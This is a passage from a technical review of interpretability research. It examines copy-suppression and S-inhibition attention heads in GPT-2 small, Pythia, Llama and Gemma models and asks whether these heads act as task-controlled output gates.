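The full model's behaviour contradicts both predictions. It still prefers Mary, but by less each time her name recurs. The longer text is probably not the reason, because Wang and colleagues saw no such decline when their extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers say the model favours Mary in about 89% of cases in DoubleIO. This is the probability that a logit difference of 2.1 implies when only the two names are considered, so it doesn't seem to be a count of right answers. The same conversion gives about 77% for TripleIO.

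The isolated circuit did better than the full model, which is suspicious because the circuit is meant to explain the model. The researchers traced this to how they had isolated the circuit and called the effect "S2 hacking", after S2, the second mention of the subject. They had averaged out everything outside the original circuit, which left the second "John" as the only word connected to the duplicate-token heads. The second "Mary" therefore could not register as a repeat, so the procedure itself gave away which name to avoid. In the full model, L8H6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attended more than twice as much to "John".

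Restoring the connections from Mary's repeats added 10 links to the circuit for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, but no new heads. The circuit's preference for Mary then fell below the full model's. The added links lower this preference because they lead the inhibition heads to suppress Mary, the correct answer. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the heads respond at least partly to repetition itself.

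Something else must still make "Mary" the more likely answer. L7H3, L7H9 and L8H10 still favour the second "John". This could be because John is the giver or because "John" is the last name before the blank, since both are true in all these prompts. A sentence like "John, who had come with Mary, gave a drink to" would separate the two explanations.

The model also does better on DoubleIO when "Mary" comes first, although the order of the names doesn't affect who gives the drink. The researchers think the previous-token head L2H2 may be where the model chooses between the repeats, because it mostly marks whichever name appears first. But the better performance is puzzling, because marking Mary more strongly should make her repeat easier to detect and so lead the model to suppress her more. The researchers leave a closer study of how the model chooses between the repeats to future work.

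A more recent comparison also suggests that the early part of the circuit responds to repetition in general. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how Pythia completes two sentences of this kind, one of which contained an extra "to" in the phrase "commuting to the station". Head L4H5, which signals the repeated name in both sentences, also signalled the repeated "to", and that second signal took an additional route through L6H5. The circuit therefore changed with the wording even though the task was the same. The extra signal may still be useful, since the model has to identify which "to" introduces the recipient.

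### When repeating the word is right

L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the model's prediction of "Mary" even though the task requires that name, so on the most direct test, its suppression doesn't follow what the task requires. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the behaviour "is not task-dependent". Their evidence comes from repeated random tokens, which have no meaning or grammatical roles in the sequence. Wang and colleagues had already seen the head suppress the correct next token in this setting. L10H7 scored higher than every other head both on this test and at suppressing names.

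L10H7 harms almost as many predictions on web text as it helps, but this count is weaker evidence against a gate than it seems. Lowering the logit of one word raises the probability of all the others, so a head that only suppressed single words would do harm only where the suppressed word came next. That is unlikely to happen nearly half the time. Many of the harmful cases probably reflect tiny differences between the head's output and the average output that replaced it in the experiment.

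The count also mixes places where L10H7 strongly suppresses a word with many where it has little effect. The random tokens and the sentences about Mary are therefore better evidence against task control.

### A false statement against a stored fact

There is one setting in which suppressing a copied word can lead to a true answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts like this one:

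> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. It preferred the false name in 96% of cases. Several heads contributed to this preference, including all three name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for almost 70% of the attention heads' contribution against it. As one would expect from copy suppression, both attend to "Google" and lower its logit (by 1.13 and 1.05) instead of raising the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

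Ortu and colleagues then took the attention that these two heads give, from the end of the prompt, to the false name and multiplied it by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

The result shows how much influence two heads can have when researchers amplify their attention. The researchers tried multiplying attention weights by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and kept 5 because it produced the most true answers. They multiplied the weights after the softmax, so the other weights did not shrink to compensate. Any weight above 0.2 then became greater than one, which an attention head can't produce by itself. With their normal attention, L10H7 and L11H10 changed the answer in only about 3.5% of prompts.

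It is also unclear which answer the task requires. The prompt starts with "Redefine", so a model that followed the instruction should arguably say "Google". On that reading, the heads suppress the right answer, as they do with "Mary". If the task is to tell the truth, they help a little. We can't tell from the experiment whether the heads distinguish between these tasks, because every prompt started with "Redefine".

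In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the original work. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. They then assembled a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts and got a similar result, with true answers rising from 5% to 46%.

They also found that the gain depends heavily on the subject matter. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". In these fields, the stronger attention made the true answer more common than the false one, but in most others the false answer was still more common. With "Honda" already in the prompt, the model may not need to recall anything, so some of the apparent shift from context to stored fact could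 be a shift from one word in the prompt to another.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads were less specialised. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised its share only from 15% to 22%.

### Changing the instruction

Dotsinski and colleagues also came close to the cleanest test by replacing "Redefine" with other instructions and leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, counting only answers that were the true or the false name. The last column gives the odds of a true answer after the change divided by the odds before it.

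| First words | Normal attention | Attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false name multiplied by five | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% | 16 times |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 times |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 times |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 times |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 times |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 times |

When the heads work normally, the instruction has little effect, and the effect is not always in the expected direction. "Fact Check" should favour the truth, yet the model repeated the false statement more often after it than after "Redefine". Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Fact Check" and "Review" often open headlines of articles that present evidence for a claim. If so, GPT-2 small is responding to the contexts in which these words usually appear rather than to their meaning as instructions.

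They observe that the gap between instructions widens once the heads are stronger, and infer that the intervention's effect depends largely on the opening words. The gap does widen in percentage points, but percentages near zero leave little room for a gap. In odds, the gap narrows, with the best instruction beating the worst by a factor of about 3.5 with normal attention and 2.3 with the stronger attention. The results are therefore compatible with the two heads suppressing the false name in much the same way whatever the instruction.

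Changing the form of the prompt had a far larger effect. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time with no intervention, although the prompt still started with "Redefine". The researchers conclude that repeating the sentence had encouraged the model to finish it the same way. Multiplying the heads' attention by five raised this share to 94%, but only among prompts where the model gave one of the two names. On about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts it now gave neither, because the heads block the false name (such as "Google") without determining what replaces it. Counting those prompts, the model gave the true answer 64% of the time.

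The experiment is limited as a test of gating because a model that hardly follows an instruction can't show whether its suppressing heads would follow one, and more prompts would not fix this. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied models that do follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned them to answer either from the prompt or from their own knowledge, as instructed, so "France" and "England" could each be the right answer to the same question. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that encodes which source the model follows. Models that separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction also did the task better.

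This direction is a better candidate for an output gate's control signal than anything known about L10H7, because it changes with the instruction. It also worked as a control in related models without the fine-tuning, but the researchers again set it themselves, so the result doesn't establish that those models use it on their own. Finding a direction in a layer also doesn't show which heads read it. To test whether copy-suppression heads do, one could shift the model's activations along this direction while holding its prediction of the copied word constant, then measure how strongly the heads suppress that word.

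## Whether other models have the same heads

Most experiments on the suppressing heads use GPT-2 small, so they don't show whether language models in general need such heads or whether the heads only result from how OpenAI built that model. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and it uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score predictions. If the heads depend on either feature, models without it shouldn't have them. If the heads control which stored item the model reads out, other models should have them too, because any language model has to choose between items in its context.

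However, finding the heads in other models wouldn't prove that they are gates. All language models copy words from earlier in the text, so heads that correct naive copying should be just as common. It helps more to know which word the heads suppress in other models, and when the heads develop during training.

### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues repeated their check of L10H7's QK circuit on every head in GPT-2 Medium, looking for heads that attend to the word the model predicts. The top two heads were among the three that most strongly oppose the right answer in the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two heads picked at random would both be among those three about once in 25,000 tries. L19H1 is probably not one of the three, because it lowers "John", which helps the task.

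Pythia is a better test of whether GPT-2's design matters, because its developers trained it without dropout and gave it separate vectors for reading and scoring tokens. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia too, though it was weaker, so neither dropout nor shared vectors are necessary for it. Shared vectors may still strengthen the effect, as the tied embeddings theory predicts, but Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including its training data.

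Even models closely related to GPT-2 small differ from it in the details. McDougall and colleagues found a head in one of Stanford's GPT-2 models that, much like L10H7, opposes "Mary" less once the name movers are removed. But this head attends equally to "Mary" and the second "John", whereas L10H7 attends mainly to "Mary".

### Anti-induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had already described suppressing heads in larger models in 2022. These heads do the opposite of induction heads, lowering the score of the word that would continue a repeated pattern. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

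McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy-suppression heads. Once induction heads have predicted a word, a copy-suppression head should attend to that word's earlier occurrence and lower the word's score, without having to detect the pattern itself.

To test this, they gave each head two scores, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and SoLU (a set of small research models). One score measured how much the head directly suppresses the token due next in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The other measured how much it suppresses the indirect object's name in the IOI task. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, in models as large as Pythia-6B.

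Looking only at heads that suppress in both settings could make the link seem closer than it is. A second comparison, which partly answers this concern, replaced the IOI task with ordinary web text at places where the model's top prediction had already appeared. No head suppressed in one setting and promoted in the other, but some suppressed in only one, so the names apply to overlapping but not identical sets of heads.

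### Weaker heads in Llama 2

McDougall and colleagues also examined the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Both have heads that suppress copying on web text, such as L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. These heads have a much smaller direct effect on the logits than those in the smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the work among them. If so, the total suppression might be no weaker, but the scores of individual heads don't measure that total.

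On the sentences about Mary and John, the direct effects in Llama 2 were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into some that promote the right name and others that oppose it. McDougall and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 probably does the task differently, perhaps without attending directly to "Mary" at the end.

This makes it harder to extend the gating account of S-inhibition heads, because that account depends on name movers that those heads can redirect. Llama 2 could still have S-inhibition heads. They act mainly through other heads, so a measure of direct effects would largely miss them. McDougall and colleagues also say they don't understand how copy suppression works in the larger models.

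### The same jobs, but not always the same heads

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can see when the heads form. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training.

Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models. Name movers appeared between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the IOI task. Copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, but how quickly they emerged and how strong they were varied between models. Tigges and colleagues didn't plot the emergence of S-inhibition heads in this way, but they found them in the finished circuits of every model that learned the task.

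The test for S-inhibition heads was fairly strict. A head qualified only if removing its position information, while keeping its name information, reduced both Mary's lead and the name movers' attention to "Mary". Heads in Pythia passed, so the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small exists there too. In Pythia-160M, only the name movers, not the copy-suppression heads, relied directly on the S-inhibition signal.

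Individual heads can lose their roles during training. L4H6 in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, yet the model's performance remained stable. To check whether the method stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the circuit passed through the expected heads. The share stayed above 70% for name movers and copy-suppression heads together, and was generally above 50% for the other steps. The roles persist even when the heads filling them change, which fits a general need for those roles better than an accident in one model.

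### Suppressing the wrong name

Tigges and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Pythia that help with the IOI task because they lower the prediction of "John", whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the prediction of "Mary". Their explanation is that both names are already strong predictions before the Pythia heads act, and the heads then suppress the name that occurs more often.

A head could suppress the wrong name, as a gate should, without any information about the task. If its query matches both names equally well, and "John" appears twice before the blank but "Mary" only once, the head gives "John" twice as much total attention and suppresses it more. To distinguish this from control by each name's role, one could repeat "Mary" as well and see whether the head then suppresses "Mary" more.

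Tigges and colleagues would have missed heads like L10H7, because when they followed the circuit through training, they counted only heads whose removal reduced Mary's lead. McDougall and colleagues scored heads by how much they lower the correct name's logit, and did find such heads in Pythia. The models may therefore contain both kinds.

### Copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through a phase early in training in which they tend to rank "John" above "Mary". The 160-million-parameter model reaches its low point at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, when it ranks "Mary" above "John" in only 31.7% of cases. Its predictions of ordinary text keep improving throughout this phase. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

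To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 heads and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences that don't repeat a name. This raised Mary's lead by 0.80 logits. They then substituted the other name only in what these heads read at the first "John", and the heads' output shifted towards that name. The heads were therefore copying names before the model could reliably suppress the wrong one.

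The head that later suppresses "John" was almost inactive at the low point. Dahiya and Blondin identified it in the finished model, traced it back through training, and then copied its finished weights into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows the results for three model sizes. The output figures measure how much the head changes the logit of "John", and a negative figure means the head lowers it.

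| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second "John", low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Attention to the second "John", end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Output towards "John", low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Output towards "John", end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Mary's lead, low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
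| Mary's lead, low point with the finished head | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |

The finished head closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. This is good evidence that what the head learns is an important part of the recovery, though not all of it.

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, removing the head that would later suppress "John" made almost no difference. By the end of training, removing the suppressing heads lowered "Mary"'s lead over "John" by 1.93 logits in one model and 1.51 in the other. The suppressing heads were different in the two models.

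These results fit the naive copying theory well and the overconfidence theory less well. At the low point, the smallest model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. Neither is close to certainty, although the head might have developed because of other texts on which the model was more confident.

The order in which copying and suppression develop doesn't rule out an output gate, since controlling what a model reads out is useful only once it can read something out. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once copying exists, or the training data may determine the order.

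It's also unclear which of GPT-2 small's suppressing heads these later heads resemble. L8H9 attends to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do, but it directly lowers the logit for "John", as a copy-suppression head might. The sharp division between heads that redirect attention and heads that lower logits may not hold outside GPT-2 small.

### What further training does to the heads

Researchers can also test a trained model's suppressing heads by changing what the model has to output. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences, some with the right ending and some with a deliberately wrong one. The table shows what happened to the main groups of heads.

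| Last word in the new training sentences | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Copy "Mary" more strongly | Become more effective | Suppress "Mary" more strongly |
| A random name | Stop copying "Mary" | Reduce attention to both names | Also disrupted |
| "John" | Copy "John" | Have almost no effect | Suppress "John" |

When every training sentence ended correctly with "Mary", that name's lead over the other name rose from about 3.5 logits to 6.3 after one pass through the data and 26.8 after a hundred. The negative name movers still grew stronger. A gate should have stopped blocking the correct name, and hedging could not have lowered the loss when that name was always right.

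Chhabra and colleagues see this as a hint that the heads matter to the task in some less obvious way. A simpler explanation is that the name movers predict "Mary" more strongly, so the negative heads have more to suppress, even if their own weights changed little. Copying the retrained L10H7 into the original model, as Dahiya and Blondin did with their suppressing heads, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

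The sentences ending in "John" give even clearer evidence against task control. After five passes, Mary's lead had fallen to −11.06. The negative name movers at first lowered "Mary", which suited the new task, but they switched to lowering "John", the new right answer. This surprised Chhabra and colleagues, but copy suppression predicts it, because the name movers now promote "John" and the negative heads oppose whatever the name movers promote.

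The S-inhibition heads matched the new requirements better. When the model had to output "John", steering attention away from that name was no longer useful, and removing these heads made no significant difference. When the right answer was a name that didn't appear in the sentence, they steered attention away from both names. But the model needed new weights to do this, and an output gate should respond to a change of task without new weights.

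When Chhabra and colleagues trained the damaged models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned, often stronger than before. This suggests the circuit is fairly robust in GPT-2 small, but they tested no other model.

### Llama 3 and Gemma 3

Recent studies of newer models have looked for heads that hinder a task, a broader category than copy suppression. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) examined four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its gates are a research tool and not part of the models. The researchers multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and adjust these numbers to make the right answers more likely.

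A gate can stay near 1 because the head is useful or because it makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If G⁺ and G⁻ are the two results for a head, its scores are

facilitating = G⁻,  interfering = 1 − G⁺,  irrelevant = G⁺ (1 − G⁻)

A head that stays near 1 despite the push towards 0 helps with the task, and one that stays near 0 despite the push towards 1 hinders it.

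Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads scored at least 0.5 for interference in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did so in all ten. Most heads therefore don't interfere consistently, and their effect depends on which other heads are active.

Copy-suppression heads could produce this kind of result, as could many other mechanisms, because they have little to suppress once the copying heads are turned down. Whether a head interferes also depends on the task. L10H7 hinders GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John but improves its predictions of web text on average. An interference score therefore can't identify a copy-suppression head without a separate check of what makes the head attend to a word.

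The negation experiments on Gemma 3 come closer, because they found heads that help lower a particular answer. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* doesn't assume that these heads all work the same way, or show that a prediction of the answer triggers them.

The direct evidence for copy suppression extends from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, but there is much less of it for the larger models. For S-inhibition heads, the evidence covers GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. We can't assume that either result holds for today's frontier models, which are far larger and have had much more post-training. For newer models with published weights, the check that McDougall and colleagues ran on GPT-2 Medium would be a reasonable first test, since it can identify candidate heads before anyone chooses a task.
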